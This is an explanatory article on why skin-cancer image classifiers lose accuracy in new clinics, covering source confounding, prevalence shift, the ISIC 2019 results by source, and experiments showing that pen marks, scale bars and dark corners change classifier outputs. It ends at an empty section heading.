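# Why skin-lesion AI loses accuracy in new clinical settings

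## How a skin-image classifier can learn the source of a picture instead of the disease

A skin-lesion classifier is a program that takes a picture of a spot or growth on the skin and gives a probability for each diagnosis on its list. Developers build these programs mainly to catch skin cancer early, especially melanoma, a cancer of the pigment-producing cells that can spread and kill and that often looks like a harmless mole (nevus). Many classifiers do about as well as dermatologists on test images from the same collections as their training images, but they often do worse on pictures from another clinic, camera or group of patients. This is partly because a photograph carries traces of where, why and with what device it was taken (its image-source context), and those circumstances tend to correlate with the diagnosis.

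### What goes in and what comes out

A skin-image classifier is usually a convolutional neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the program processes a labelled picture, compares its output with the label, adjusts its parameters and moves on to the next picture (Fujisawa, Inoue and Nakamura, 2019, *The Possibility of Deep Learning-Based, Computer-Aided Skin Tumor Classifiers*). A last step, the softmax function, rescales the outputs so that they lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. A program trained on seven diagnoses therefore divides a total probability of 100% among those seven, even when the picture shows an eighth. For a yes-or-no answer, the developers choose a threshold, and the program flags every lesion whose probability of cancer is above it.

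Before convolutional networks, engineers chose which features a program measured, such as border asymmetry or average colour, and they first filtered out hair, gel bubbles and ink. A convolutional network finds its own features in the training images. This made classifiers much more accurate, but nothing in the training marks ink as irrelevant, so the network will learn to use ink if it helps predict the training labels.

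A clinical image is an ordinary photograph of the skin taken with a camera or phone. A dermoscopic image is a magnified picture taken through a dermatoscope, a hand-held instrument that suppresses surface glare and shows structures below the surface. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues note that dermoscopic images show fine detail such as pigment patterns, while clinical images show more of the surroundings, including neighbouring lesions. The stray content also differs, with ruler markings and dark corners in dermoscopic images and clothing and skin markings in clinical ones.

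Training images come from existing collections of skin pictures with diagnoses. These include the archives of specialist clinics and teaching atlases such as the *Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy*, which came with a CD-ROM of 1,044 dermoscopic images. Teledermatology services, which send photographs to a dermatologist elsewhere, also accumulate pictures, as do practices that cut out suspicious lesions and send them to a pathologist. *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) describes one of the most widely used public sets, which contains 10,015 dermoscopic images in seven diagnostic classes from a hospital department in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland.

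Tests of these programs often use four measures. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the program flags, and specificity is the share of healthy or benign cases that it leaves unflagged. Both depend on the score threshold for flagging a case, and a developer can always move the threshold to raise one at the expense of the other. Balanced accuracy is the share of correct answers for each diagnosis, averaged over the diagnoses, which keeps a common diagnosis from dominating the result. If a program labels every case a nevus in a set of 95 nevi and 5 melanomas, it is right in 95% of cases, but its balanced accuracy is 50%. *A comprehensive study of skin lesion segmentation and classification* recommends balanced accuracy, among other measures, for HAM10000, where nevi are the majority. AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly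 chosen malignant case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

The value of these numbers depends on the test images. An internal test uses held-out images from the same sources as the training images, while external validation uses images from sources that contributed nothing to training. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* (Sonune, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 125 studies and found that researchers most often test on images held out from the dataset they trained on. Those images may not be independent of the training images. HAM10000 contains several pictures of some lesions, taken at different magnifications or with different cameras, so splitting it by image rather than by patient can put one picture of a melanoma in the training set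 and another in the test set.

### What changes between one clinic and the next

| What changes | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | The same lesion gives a different picture | A dermatoscope in one clinic, a phone in another |
| Disease mix | Each diagnosis makes up a different share of cases | Mostly nevi in screening, many cancers before surgery |
| Case selection | Lesions enter the dataset by a different rule | Only lesions that a doctor sent for biopsy |
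| Patients | The people differ | Age, skin tone, sun damage, number of moles |
| Diagnoses absent from training | The clinic sees conditions that the program has no name for | Unpigmented lesions, which HAM10000 leaves out |
| Reference standard | A different method fixes the true diagnosis | Histopathology (a pathologist's study of the tissue), follow-up, agreement between experts |

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) expresses part of this list mathematically. Let Y be the diagnosis, Z the physical lesion, and X the picture. The disease affects the lesion, and the lesion and the camera both affect the picture. A different mix of diseases changes P(Y), and a disease that looks different in different patients changes P(Z|Y). A different camera changes P(X|Z), a change the paper calls acquisition shift.

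A change in P(Y), here the share of lesions that are malignant, can by itself change a classifier's score even if the classifier handles each lesion the same way. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of cancers and clears 80% of benign lesions. Where half of all lesions are malignant, it is right in 85% of cases, and 82% of the lesions it flags are cancers. Where 5% are malignant, it is right in 80.5% of cases, and only 19% of the lesions it flags are cancers. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC stay the same, provided that the lesions within each group look the same as before. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) warns that accuracy, one of the most common measures in medical image analysis, changes with prevalence in this way, and that a decision rule tuned at one prevalence may not suit another.

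Case selection works differently because it filters the data rather than reflecting a difference in the world. Castro and colleagues give the example of skin lesions, which are biopsied only if dermoscopy raises suspicion. A dataset labelled only by biopsy therefore does not represent pigmented lesions in general. Its benign cases are presumably harder to classify than average, since each looked suspicious to a doctor. Collecting more biopsies would not fix this because, as Fujisawa and colleagues note, it is unethical to remove plainly benign lesions just to confirm the label.

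These things mostly change together from one clinic to the next. The Queensland pictures in HAM10000 come from a primary care practice whose patients typically have severe sun damage. One doctor took them all, and the team extracted images with a matching histopathology report. The Vienna pictures come from a referral centre for people at high risk of melanoma, many of whom have many nevi. A follow-up programme there photographs nevi with a fixed system, usually every 6 to 12 months, and Tschandl and colleagues accepted a nevus as benign without biopsy if it had not changed over three visits or a year and a half. Doctors also photographed some of the melanomas in that series with a second camera. Other Vienna pictures are scans of old slide film that the department produced for teaching and archiving.

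Training on one of these two collections and testing on the other therefore changes the device, the patients, the disease mix, the case selection and the reference standard all at once. The Vienna and Barcelona archives behind the 2019 ISIC challenge, a public competition, differ in a similar way. In the dermatology data used in *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022), the US clinics and the test set from Australia and New Zealand also differed in devices, population, disease rates and season. A drop in accuracy between two such sets could come from any of these differences.

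### Confounding by source

People photograph skin for different reasons, such as to record a change in a mole, to document a follow-up visit, or to illustrate a typical case in a textbook. The reason helps determine the room, the device, the distance and what else appears in the picture, and it is also associated with the chance of cancer. Statisticians call this confounding, where a common cause links two things that have no direct connection. For example, *CAMEO* (2026), a study of fairness in skin diagnosis, notes that clinicians measure the lesions that worry them. A ruler in the frame is therefore associated with malignancy, whatever the lesion looks like.

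A source cue is a visible trace that a classifier can use in this way instead of the lesion. The cue does predict cancer in the clinic that supplied the training images, so a classifier that uses it will make fewer mistakes there. But the classifier is then relying partly on the suspicion of a doctor who has already seen the patient, and in another clinic the cue may indicate something else or nothing at all.

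Suppose Clinic A supplies 900 benign and 100 malignant images, and Clinic B supplies 100 benign and 900 malignant ones. A model trained on all 2,000 images might learn only to tell the clinics apart. It would then give every picture from B the same high malignancy score and every picture from A the same low one.

The model's AUC is the probability that it ranks a random malignant image from the pool above a random benign one, with ties counting half. The malignant image comes from B with probability 0.9 and the benign one from A with probability 0.9, so the model ranks the pair correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Both images come from A with probability 0.09 and both from B with probability 0.09, and these pairs are ties. The model ranks the remaining 0.01 of pairs the wrong way round. The pooled AUC is therefore 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.90.

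Within clinic A or clinic B, every image has the same score, so every pair of malignant and benign images is a tie and the AUC is 0.5. The AUC is also 0.5 at a third clinic, unless that clinic's malignant images happen to look more like B's than its benign ones do. An internal test does not reveal the problem, because a random held-out tenth of the pool has the same link between clinic and diagnosis and gives an AUC of 0.90 again. Balanced accuracy does not reveal it either, since it is also 90% on the pool. Plain accuracy is misleading even within one clinic. In clinic A, the model calls every image benign and is right 90% of the time, but it misses all 100 cancers.

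A real classifier would probably learn at least something about the disease. In one study of chest X-rays, the network did, but it also learned a good deal about the hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Ranking the pooled test images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on images from both hospitals reached 0.931 on the pooled images, but 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai and 0.733 on those from the NIH. It reached 0.815 on images from a third source, in Indiana.

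It would be easy to read the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 as skill lost on the way to Indiana. But 0.815 is no lower than the network's scores inside its own two hospitals. The pooled figure was too high to begin with, because it gave credit for knowing which hospital a picture came from. The practical difference is large. With the threshold set for about 95% sensitivity in each test, specificity was 71% on the pool and 23% in Indiana. (Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its AUC could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885.)

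The same team then got stronger evidence by varying the confounding on purpose. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. Pneumonia was always present in 5% of patients overall, and only the split of cases between the hospitals changed. With equal rates at both hospitals, the network's AUC was 0.739 on the pooled data and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it was 0.899 on the pooled data and 0.641 in Indiana. With those rates reversed, it was 0.849 and 0.683. The AUC on the pooled data rose as the link between hospital and disease grew stronger. The Indiana figures suggest that performance elsewhere fell, though the small number of cases makes this less certain.

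Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which hospital a chest X-ray came from, and it correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. Metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image helped, but most regions of an image were enough on their own. Within Mount Sinai, a network also distinguished portable scans taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without an error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different makers, and the team noticed the difference in the images only when they reviewed them by hand.

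External validation exposes cues that are peculiar to one site, but not cues that exist everywhere. Zech and colleagues mention the chest tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A classifier that relies on the tube may perform well at many hospitals and still miss the untreated patients it should find. Similarly, if clinicians everywhere lay rulers beside the lesions that worry them, a skin classifier that relies on rulers could pass an external test.

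### The missing record of how a picture came about

Zech and colleagues could trace part of the problem because most of the portable scans had the department recorded with them. Radiology has such records largely because of DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine), a standard that stores an image and its details in one file. Caffery, Rotemberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of DICOM in Artificial Intelligence for Skin Disease*, explain that these details cover the patient, the examination and the equipment, and that the standard is ubiquitous in radiology but little used for skin images. Most skin images are clinical photographs from mobile devices, and the cameras are often consumer products that are unlikely to support DICOM. The standard first appeared in 1985 and its first extension for dermatology in 2020, according to *The Future of Precision Prevention for Advanced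 Melanoma*.

DICOM files can lack information about how a picture was taken. *A patient-centric dataset of images and metadata for identifying melanomas* describes a public collection available as DICOM files, but nobody recorded which devices were used at the time, so the files don't include that information. *Medical Image Data and Datasets in the Era of Machine Learning* notes that in radiology, too, people leave fields blank or fill them in wrongly, and that removing patients' identities can also remove useful details. The HAM10000 team had no reliable record of which pictures were dermoscopic, so they labelled 1,501 by hand and trained a network to sort more than 30,000 others.

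A tester who does not know where each image came from cannot compute a score within each source. In the invented example, if the 2,000 images had arrived in one folder without the clinics' names, the tester could have computed only the overall AUC of 0.90.

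## The 2019 ISIC challenge: images from Vienna and Barcelona

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) keeps a large public archive of dermoscopic images and runs competitions in which teams train classifiers on one set of images and submit diagnoses for another. In the 2019 competition, the organisers knew which clinic each test image came from, so they could compute a score for each source as well as an overall score. Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022) reported the results in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*.

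The teams received 25,331 training images with their diagnoses. The images came from HAM10000, collected in Vienna and Queensland, and BCN20000, collected at the Hospital Clínic in Barcelona. ISIC's data page also credits a third source, labelled MSK. The images cover eight diagnoses: nevus, melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma (two other common skin cancers), actinic keratosis (a scaly patch of sun damage that can turn into cancer), and three kinds of benign growth.

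The test set had 8,238 images, and no lesion appeared in both the training and test sets. Most of the test images came from the same centres as the training images, but some came from Turkey, New Zealand, Sweden and Argentina, which had supplied no training images. A pathologist's report confirmed every malignant lesion. For benign lesions without a biopsy, the organisers accepted the unanimous opinion of at least three experts, a period of monitoring, or confocal microscopy, which shows cells without cutting the skin.

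Sixty-four teams submitted 129 sets of predictions based on the images alone. The organisers ranked them by balanced accuracy and asked 18 dermatologists to classify samples of the test images.

### Why the scores were lower on Barcelona's images

The best algorithm had a balanced accuracy of 82.0% on the Vienna images and 58.8% on the Barcelona images. The other algorithms had similar drops, averaging 22.3 percentage points. Mean AUC fell from 0.981 to 0.907, which means that the share of wrongly ranked pairs rose almost fivefold, from 1.9% to 9.3%.

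The algorithms more likely did worse on the Barcelona images because the cases were harder and the pictures less standardised than because the hospital was unfamiliar. Both centres had supplied training images, and the algorithms had plenty from Barcelona to learn from. HAM10000 accounts for only 10,015 of the 25,331 training images, so most came from Barcelona and the MSK source.

That was partly deliberate, because Combalia and colleagues wanted the Barcelona set to be closer to everyday practice than HAM10000. For HAM10000, Tschandl and colleagues removed out-of-focus pictures, centred many of the lesions by hand, and corrected images that were dark or had a yellow or green tint. They also left out lesions that had no pigment, were under the nails, or were on mucous membranes.

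Leaving out unpigmented lesions probably makes a considerable difference. Across the whole test set, the top 25 algorithms recognised 83% of pigmented nevi but only 35% of unpigmented ones. For melanoma, the figures were 71% and 46%. The algorithms classified about a quarter of the unpigmented nevi and melanomas as basal cell carcinoma, which is usually pink. Crust also reduced accuracy, and the algorithms recognised only 35% of crusted nevi.

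Another part of the gap comes from diseases that were missing from the training images. The median algorithm scored 68% on Vienna's images and 42% on Barcelona's. Excluding those diseases raises the Barcelona score to 49%, so they account for about 7 of the 26 points. The other 19 come from diseases that the teams had training images for.

The images from the four other countries are the only ones in the challenge that amount to external validation. They are presumably the group labelled "external" in the breakdown by source. The top 25 algorithms recognised 92% of the nevi and 75% of the melanomas in this group, compared with 74% and 70% in Barcelona. They did better on clinics they had no images from than on one they had thousands from. This shows that the difficulty of the cases can matter more than whether the source is familiar. A new clinic could still reduce accuracy, since the label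 places these images with the Vienna benchmark and they may have gone through similar cleaning.

### Diseases missing from the training images

The test set included conditions absent from the training images, such as scars, eczema, psoriasis, infections and patches of unusually dark or pale skin. Combalia and colleagues put these in a ninth category called "not trained", and an algorithm got credit for assigning such an image to it. All of these images seem to have come from Barcelona, since the breakdown by source lists no other origin for them.

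A classifier that ends in a softmax over eight diagnoses has no natural way to signal that an image belongs to none of them. Some algorithms rejected an image if it fitted none of the known diagnoses. Others used entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, expecting an unfamiliar disease to get similar scores for several diagnoses. The winning team collected its own pictures of healthy skin, warts, cysts and other benign changes, and trained its program to recognise these as a ninth class. The top algorithm got 1.6% of the "not trained" images right.

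The top 25 algorithms averaged 11% accuracy, the same as random guessing among nine categories. They labeled 32.4% of the images basal cell carcinoma, 7.8% melanoma and 6.9% squamous cell carcinoma. In total, they labeled 47.1% malignant, although the category consists mainly of scars and benign inflammation. If doctors had relied on these answers to decide whom to biopsy, almost half of these patients might have had an unnecessary procedure.

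The mistakes followed patterns. The algorithms mistook 44% of scars and 36% of inflammatory lesions for basal cell carcinoma, probably because all three tend to be pink. They also mistook 31% of the normal variants, which include patches of extra pigment, for melanoma.

The scoring rule may be one reason the leading teams did so badly on the ninth category. It counts for only a ninth of balanced accuracy, so a team that ignored it lost at most 11 percentage points. Using the category also carried a risk, because a team would lose points on the other eight diagnoses whenever it wrongly put an image in it. In the comparison with dermatologists, all the algorithms averaged 6% on this category, while the top three averaged 1%.

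The dermatologists got 26% right. They had at least two years of regular experience with dermoscopy, and they classified images in sets of 30, giving 2,460 answers on 1,269 images. Their score was also low, but well above that of the algorithms. With so few readers, the true figure could plausibly be between 17% and 35%. On most other diagnoses, the top three algorithms did as well as the dermatologists or better. They recognised 76% of nevi, compared with 56% for the dermatologists, and 91% of basal cell carcinomas, compared with 70%. They recognised 70% of melanomas, compared with 62%, but this difference could be due to chance.

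A test limited to the eight known diagnoses would therefore have made the best algorithms look at least as good as dermatologists on almost all of them. Many earlier comparisons were limited in this way. The dermatologists also worked from still pictures and couldn't examine or question a patient, which probably made the unusual conditions harder for them to diagnose than in a clinic.

### The MoleMax images

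HAM10000 combines the Queensland pictures with three sets from Vienna: the scanned slides, the current image database, and the pictures from the follow-up programme, which uses a fixed MoleMax HD system.

The next table compares the training images from each source with the test results. The training counts for Vienna and Queensland come from Tschandl and colleagues. *Assessing the Generalizability of Deep Learning Models* (Oloruntoba, Vestergaard and colleagues, 2022) lists totals for all 25,331 images. The Barcelona counts are those totals minus HAM10000, so they include any images from MSK. The last two columns are averages for the top 25 algorithms in the challenge.

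| Source | Melanomas in training | Nevi in training | Test melanomas recognised | Test nevi recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna, MoleMax | 24 | 3,720 | 0% | 99% |
| Vienna, current database | 680 | 1,832 | 71% | 88% |
| Vienna, scanned slides | 67 | 350 | 100% | 90% |
| Queensland | 342 | 803 | 68% | 73% |
| Barcelona | about 3,400 | about 6,200 | 70% | 74% |
| Other countries | none | none | 75% | 92% |

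On the MoleMax pictures, the algorithms classified 99.0% of the nevi correctly but labelled every melanoma a nevus. Combalia and colleagues think this probably happened because the proportions of melanomas and nevi differ so much between sources.

The training counts show how strong that effect could be. The MoleMax images contain one melanoma for every 155 nevi, while the rest of HAM10000 contains one for every 2.7 (1,089 melanomas and 2,985 nevi). Knowing only that an image came from the MoleMax therefore lowers the odds of melanoma versus nevus by a factor of about 57. For melanoma versus all other diagnoses, the factor is about 36.

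Suppose a lesion has a feature that is 20 times as common in melanomas as in nevi. By Bayes' rule, this feature multiplies the odds of melanoma versus nevus by 20. For a picture from one of the other HAM10000 sources, the odds become 20 × 1,089/2,985, or about 7.3 to 1, which is an 88% probability of melanoma. For a MoleMax picture, they become 20 × 24/3,720, or about 0.13 to 1, which is 11%. A classifier that has learned these odds and can recognize MoleMax pictures would call the lesion a melanoma in the first case and a nevus in the second.

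This is in a sense the correct way to use the information, because nearly every lesion in the follow-up programme is a nevus and a classifier that calls them all nevi will rarely be wrong. But doctors run the programme to find the few early melanomas, and such a classifier would miss all of them.

Source information also improves the overall score. About 98% of the melanomas in HAM10000 come from sources other than the MoleMax, but only 45% of the nevi do. A program that could recognise MoleMax pictures and do nothing else would have an AUC of 0.77 for telling melanomas from nevi across the collection. (With a yes-or-no cue, the AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two shares.)

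The 0% must be based on very few melanomas. The main text of the paper doesn't give the number of MoleMax melanomas in the test set, but ISIC lists 1,512 test images for the 2018 challenge, which used HAM10000. If the Vienna part of the 2019 test was about that size and had the same make-up as the training images, it contained about 600 MoleMax pictures, including four melanomas. Some of the 1,512 images came from other countries, so the real number of melanomas may be even lower.

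Four melanomas are far too few to estimate a detection rate. Having 25 algorithms doesn't help much, since they learned from mostly the same images and were all tested on the same four melanomas. The 100% for scanned slides may also be due to chance. The figure for nevi is much more reliable, because it presumably comes from hundreds of pictures. It is a little surprising, though, because the doctors in the programme mainly monitor nevi that look atypical, which one might expect to be harder than average to classify.

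The missed melanomas may have another explanation. The programme exists to catch melanomas early, when they can look very much like nevi. A doctor may recognise them by a change since the last visit, which a classifier cannot detect from a single picture. If so, an algorithm could miss them even if it had learned nothing about the MoleMax.

Researchers could test this with HAM10000, because it includes pictures from a second camera for some of the MoleMax melanomas, and the pictures of each lesion share an identifier. They could train a classifier without these lesions and then compare its scores on the two pictures of each one. If it consistently gave the MoleMax picture a much lower melanoma score, the cause would have to be the camera or something else about how the doctors took and processed the picture, since the lesion is the same in both.

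The device also correlates with whether a pathologist examined the lesion. Pathologists examined every lesion in the Queensland images but only 1.2% of those in the MoleMax images, or about 47 pictures. Of those, 24 show melanomas, so roughly half of the MoleMax pictures with a pathology report show a melanoma. For the rest of the MoleMax images, a doctor probably decided against a biopsy, which is evidence that the lesion is benign. A classifier that recognises the MoleMax can use the device as a sign of that decision.

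Other researchers can't easily repeat the breakdown by source. ISIC's platform will score a new algorithm on the 2019 test images, but ISIC doesn't release the diagnoses for those images, and the accompanying file lists only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location on the body.

### Training in Vienna and testing in Barcelona

*NeuroPlast* (Vaussenat, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about a new component for neural networks, but it also reports an external validation on Barcelona's images. When a network trained on HAM10000 was run on BCN20000 without any adjustment, its accuracy fell from 81.7% to 65.2%. Its sensitivity for melanoma, the share of melanomas it detected, fell from 45.2% to 18.6%.

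The 81.7% was somewhat too high because it came from a split by image. When the team kept all pictures of a lesion on the same side of the split, accuracy was 79.5%. The 45.2% may also be a little high, because it comes from the same split by image (the results for the seven diagnoses combine to give 81.7%).

The fall in accuracy also reflects the different mix of diseases in the two collections. In HAM10000, 67% of the images are nevi and 11% are melanomas. In the rest of the ISIC 2019 training set, which comes mainly from Barcelona, 40% are nevi and 22% are melanomas. The network correctly classified 95.6% of nevi in HAM10000 but did much worse on most other diagnoses, so its accuracy would fall on a collection with fewer nevi even if nothing else changed.

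We estimate that the disease mix alone accounts for 10 to 13 of the 16.5 points lost. If the network had recognised each diagnosis as often as it did in HAM10000, but on images with the mix found in the rest of the ISIC set, its accuracy would have been about 72%. The figure falls to about 69% if we include squamous cell carcinoma and count all of those cases as errors, since HAM10000 has no separate class for it. The estimate is rough because the images that the team used from BCN20000 may have had a different mix.

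The disease mix cannot explain the fall in melanoma sensitivity. Either the melanomas in Barcelona looked different, perhaps because more were unpigmented, or the images differed in other ways.

The top 25 algorithms in the 2019 challenge recognised 70% of Barcelona's melanomas after training on images from both cities. The Barcelona training images may explain only part of the difference between 70% and 18.6%, because this network was much weaker to start with. It recognised fewer than half of the melanomas in its own collection, and standard networks first trained on 1.2 million everyday photographs beat it on HAM10000. A stronger network's recognition rate might have fallen less in Barcelona.

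### Testing in Denmark

Oloruntoba and colleagues used the 2019 training images to study whether a classifier should learn from pictures taken with many devices or with only one. Variety might help, since a classifier trained on pictures from many cameras should work better with a new one.

They trained three networks with the same design. The first learned from the 25,331 ISIC images, which came from many devices. The second learned from 25,331 dermoscopic images from the company MoleMap, all taken with the same type of camera and chosen to match the number of ISIC images for each diagnosis. The third learned from 177,475 MoleMap images, some of them clinical photographs. The team then measured how well each network separated malignant from benign lesions in its own collection and in three others. The table gives the AUCs.

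| Training images | Own collection | Denmark | Queensland | ISIC 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2019, many devices (25,331) | 0.950 | 0.759 | 0.850 | 0.763 |
| MoleMap, one camera type (25,331) | 0.877 | 0.831 | 0.864 | 0.815 |
| MoleMap, one camera type (177,475) | 0.960 | 0.861 | 0.876 | 0.828 |

The first two networks make the fairest comparison, because they had the same number of images of each disease. On its own collection, the ISIC network scored higher, at 0.950 against 0.877. In Denmark it scored lower, at 0.759 against 0.831. Anyone choosing between the two from internal tests would have picked the one that did worse in Denmark.

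Reliance on cues to an image's source would produce this pattern. In the ISIC images, the source is quite predictive of the diagnosis, so learning these cues can raise the internal AUC without helping in Denmark. Images from a single type of camera contain less of this information.

But there are other possible reasons. Dermatologists had labelled the MoleMap images from photographs, and very few of the lesions had a biopsy. Wrong labels would lower that network's score on its own collection. Oloruntoba and colleagues also raise the possibility that the ISIC images were of poorer quality. The experiment shows that the MoleMap images were better training material for the Danish test, but it can't show that using one type of camera was the reason.

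The other two tests provide less evidence. In Queensland, the difference between the matched networks was small enough to be due to chance. The ISIC 2020 collection is not really external for a network trained on ISIC 2019. According to ISIC, it includes images from Vienna and Barcelona, and Oloruntoba and colleagues note that 59 of its images were also in the 2019 training set. They also describe the collection inconsistently, reporting 584 melanomas as the only malignant cases in one place and 5,995 malignant images in another.

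The Danish set is the most useful of the three because it comes from a different country and from ordinary medical practice. General practitioners in 50 practices took the pictures after an hour of training, using an iPhone 6 with a dermoscopic attachment. Of the 569 lesions, 158 counted as malignant. Four dermatologists judged the cases remotely. On average, they flagged 82.9% of the malignant lesions and cleared 79.2% of the benign ones. At the same sensitivity, the ISIC network cleared fewer than half of the benign lesions, while the large MoleMap network cleared 72%. Unlike the networks, the dermatologists also had information about the patients and several views of each lesion.

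Poor photography explains only part of the loss. Some lesions were off-centre or partly outside the frame, and some images showed several lesions. The ISIC network's AUC was 0.591 on images that raters judged to be poor, though there were so few of these that the true value is very uncertain. On good images its AUC was 0.794, still far below the 0.950 on its own collection.

The cases also differed. Only 20 of the 158 malignant lesions were melanomas. Most of the others were basal cell carcinomas, or belonged to a combined group of actinic keratoses and very early squamous cell cancers that the team counted as malignant. Among the benign lesions, 95 were labeled "other", and some of these may have been conditions absent from the ISIC network's training data. The reference standard was also weaker, as only 221 of the 569 lesions had been biopsied. In the original collection of 600, 308 diagnoses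 were based on a single visit to a dermatologist, so some of the network's apparent errors may be labeling errors.

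## The same lesion pictured differently: pen marks, rulers, dark corners and retakes

The lesions and the photography both differed between Vienna, Barcelona and Denmark, so it is hard to say how much of a lower score came from the photography. Researchers can isolate this effect by giving a classifier two pictures of the same lesion. The patient, the diagnosis, the reason for including the case and any mistake in the reference standard are then the same for both, so if the classifier gives different answers, the difference between the pictures must be the cause.

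Pairing also makes small experiments more informative. If a change to the picture had no systematic effect, about as many benign lesions would switch from "malignant" to "benign" as from "benign" to "malignant". When 40 switch in one direction and almost none in the other, chance is not a plausible explanation, even with only 100 lesions. In an unpaired comparison, part of the difference might arise because one group contained harder lesions.

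A paired test can't tell us how often the change occurs in practice, or why the classifier responds to it.

### Pen marks

Dermatologists often draw on the skin around a lesion before they cut it out, usually with a violet surgical marker. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, by Winkler, Fink and colleagues in Heidelberg (2019), tested whether this ink affects a classifier approved for sale in Europe as a medical device. The test images showed 107 nevi and 23 melanomas. Each of the 130 lesions appeared without ink, with ink, and in a version cropped close to the lesion.

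Adding ink raised the share of melanomas the network flagged from 95.7% to 100%, but it lowered the share of harmless moles (nevi) the network cleared from 84.1% to 45.8%. False alarms rose from 17 to 58, so the ink caused the network to mistake at least 41 moles for melanomas.

In a clinic that checked 1,000 lesions, including 50 melanomas, the network would raise about 150 false alarms at the first specificity and about 515 at the second. A real clinic's total would fall between the two, because doctors don't mark every mole. If they marked one mole in five, specificity would be about 76%.

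The AUC fell much less, from 0.969 to 0.922. The ink seems to have raised the scores of most lesions, which pushed many nevi over the threshold but left most melanomas ranked above most nevi. If every picture had ink, a higher threshold would remove many of these false positives. But no single threshold suits a clinic where only some pictures have ink.

The network missed only one of the 23 melanomas to begin with, so its sensitivity could hardly have improved. The sample was also too small to detect a small loss.

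The cropped pictures gave the best result, with every melanoma flagged and 97.2% of the nevi cleared. That is better than the result for the pictures without ink, so cropping must have done more than remove the marks. It may have removed other distracting background, or helped by making the lesion fill more of the frame. Fujisawa and colleagues noticed that their network's output depended on the size of the tumour in the picture.

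### Rulers and scale bars

The best-known claim about rulers comes from *Automated classification of skin lesions* (2018), in which Narla, Kuprel and colleagues reported that their algorithm was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. They explained that lesions pictured with rulers were more often malignant in their data. Later papers have often repeated this claim, but it was a remark in a three-page commentary, not the result of a controlled experiment. Lesions that doctors measure also tend to look more suspicious, so a classifier unaffected by rulers would still flag pictures with rulers more often.

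Separating the two explanations requires adding a ruler to a picture that had none. Winkler, Kommoss and colleagues (2021) did something close to this with scale bars, the small printed rulers that some dermatoscopes put in the image. They digitally added bars from different manufacturers to pictures of 107 nevi and 23 melanomas, making six altered versions of each picture. They tested Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial network trained on more than 150,000 images.

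Without a scale bar in the image, the network flagged 87.0% of the melanomas (sensitivity) and cleared 87.9% of the nevi (specificity). None of the six scale bars changed sensitivity significantly. Four reduced specificity to 43.9% or less, and the worst reduced it to 0%, meaning the network called every nevus a melanoma.

The other two bars had little effect. The design of the bar matters, so "rulers" is too broad a category for a test. A hospital that switches to a dermatoscope from another manufacturer could get many more false alarms from the same software, or see no change.

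The experiment shows that a bar can change the network's answer, which the 2018 remark couldn't show. It is reasonable to guess that the network had learned to associate rulers with cancer, but the experiment doesn't show this, because an unfamiliar object in the picture might raise the score even without that association. Testing the guess would require counting how often each kind of bar appeared with melanomas and with nevi in the product's training images.

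### Dark corners

A dermatoscope has a round field of view and a camera has a rectangular sensor, so dermoscopic images often have dark corners. Sies, Winkler and colleagues (2021), in *Dark corner artefact and diagnostic performance of a market-approved neural network for skin cancer classification*, added small, medium and large dark corners to pictures of 233 lesions, 60 of them malignant. They also used Moleanalyzer-pro.

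Small and medium dark corners made little difference. Large ones reduced specificity from 96.5% to 87.9%, raising false alarms from 6 to 21 among 173 benign lesions, while sensitivity and AUC stayed about the same. The effect was much smaller than that of ink or the worst scale bars, but a clinic would still notice it.

The table puts the three experiments side by side, with the percentages converted to numbers of lesions.

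| Picture | Malignant lesions flagged | Benign lesions cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Pen-mark study: no ink | 22 of 23 | 90 of 107 |
| Ink | 23 of 23 | 49 of 107 |
| Cropped close to the lesion | 23 of 23 | 104 of 107 |
| Scale-bar study: no bar | 20 of 23 | 94 of 107 |
| The four bars with a clear effect | 20 to 22 of 23 | 0 to 47 of 107 |
| Dark-corner study: no dark corners | 54 of 60 | 167 of 173 |
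| Large dark corners | No significant change | 152 of 173 |

All the clear effects are on specificity, as expected if the cues raise scores. Most melanomas already score above the threshold, so the lesions pushed over it are mainly nevi. A cue associated with benign lesions would lower scores and cause melanomas to be missed, as the look of MoleMax images may have done in the ISIC challenge. The Heidelberg experiments didn't test such a cue, so they don't show that source cues are harmless to patients with cancer.

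*Multi-Class CNN for Classification of Multispectral and Autofluorescence Skin Lesion Clinical Images* mentions such cues as rulers, coloured circles, gel bubbles, black frames and doctors' pen marks in the ISIC archive, which is used to train many classifiers. The Heidelberg results apply to the software versions on sale at the time, and the manufacturer may have changed the software since.

### Retakes and rotations

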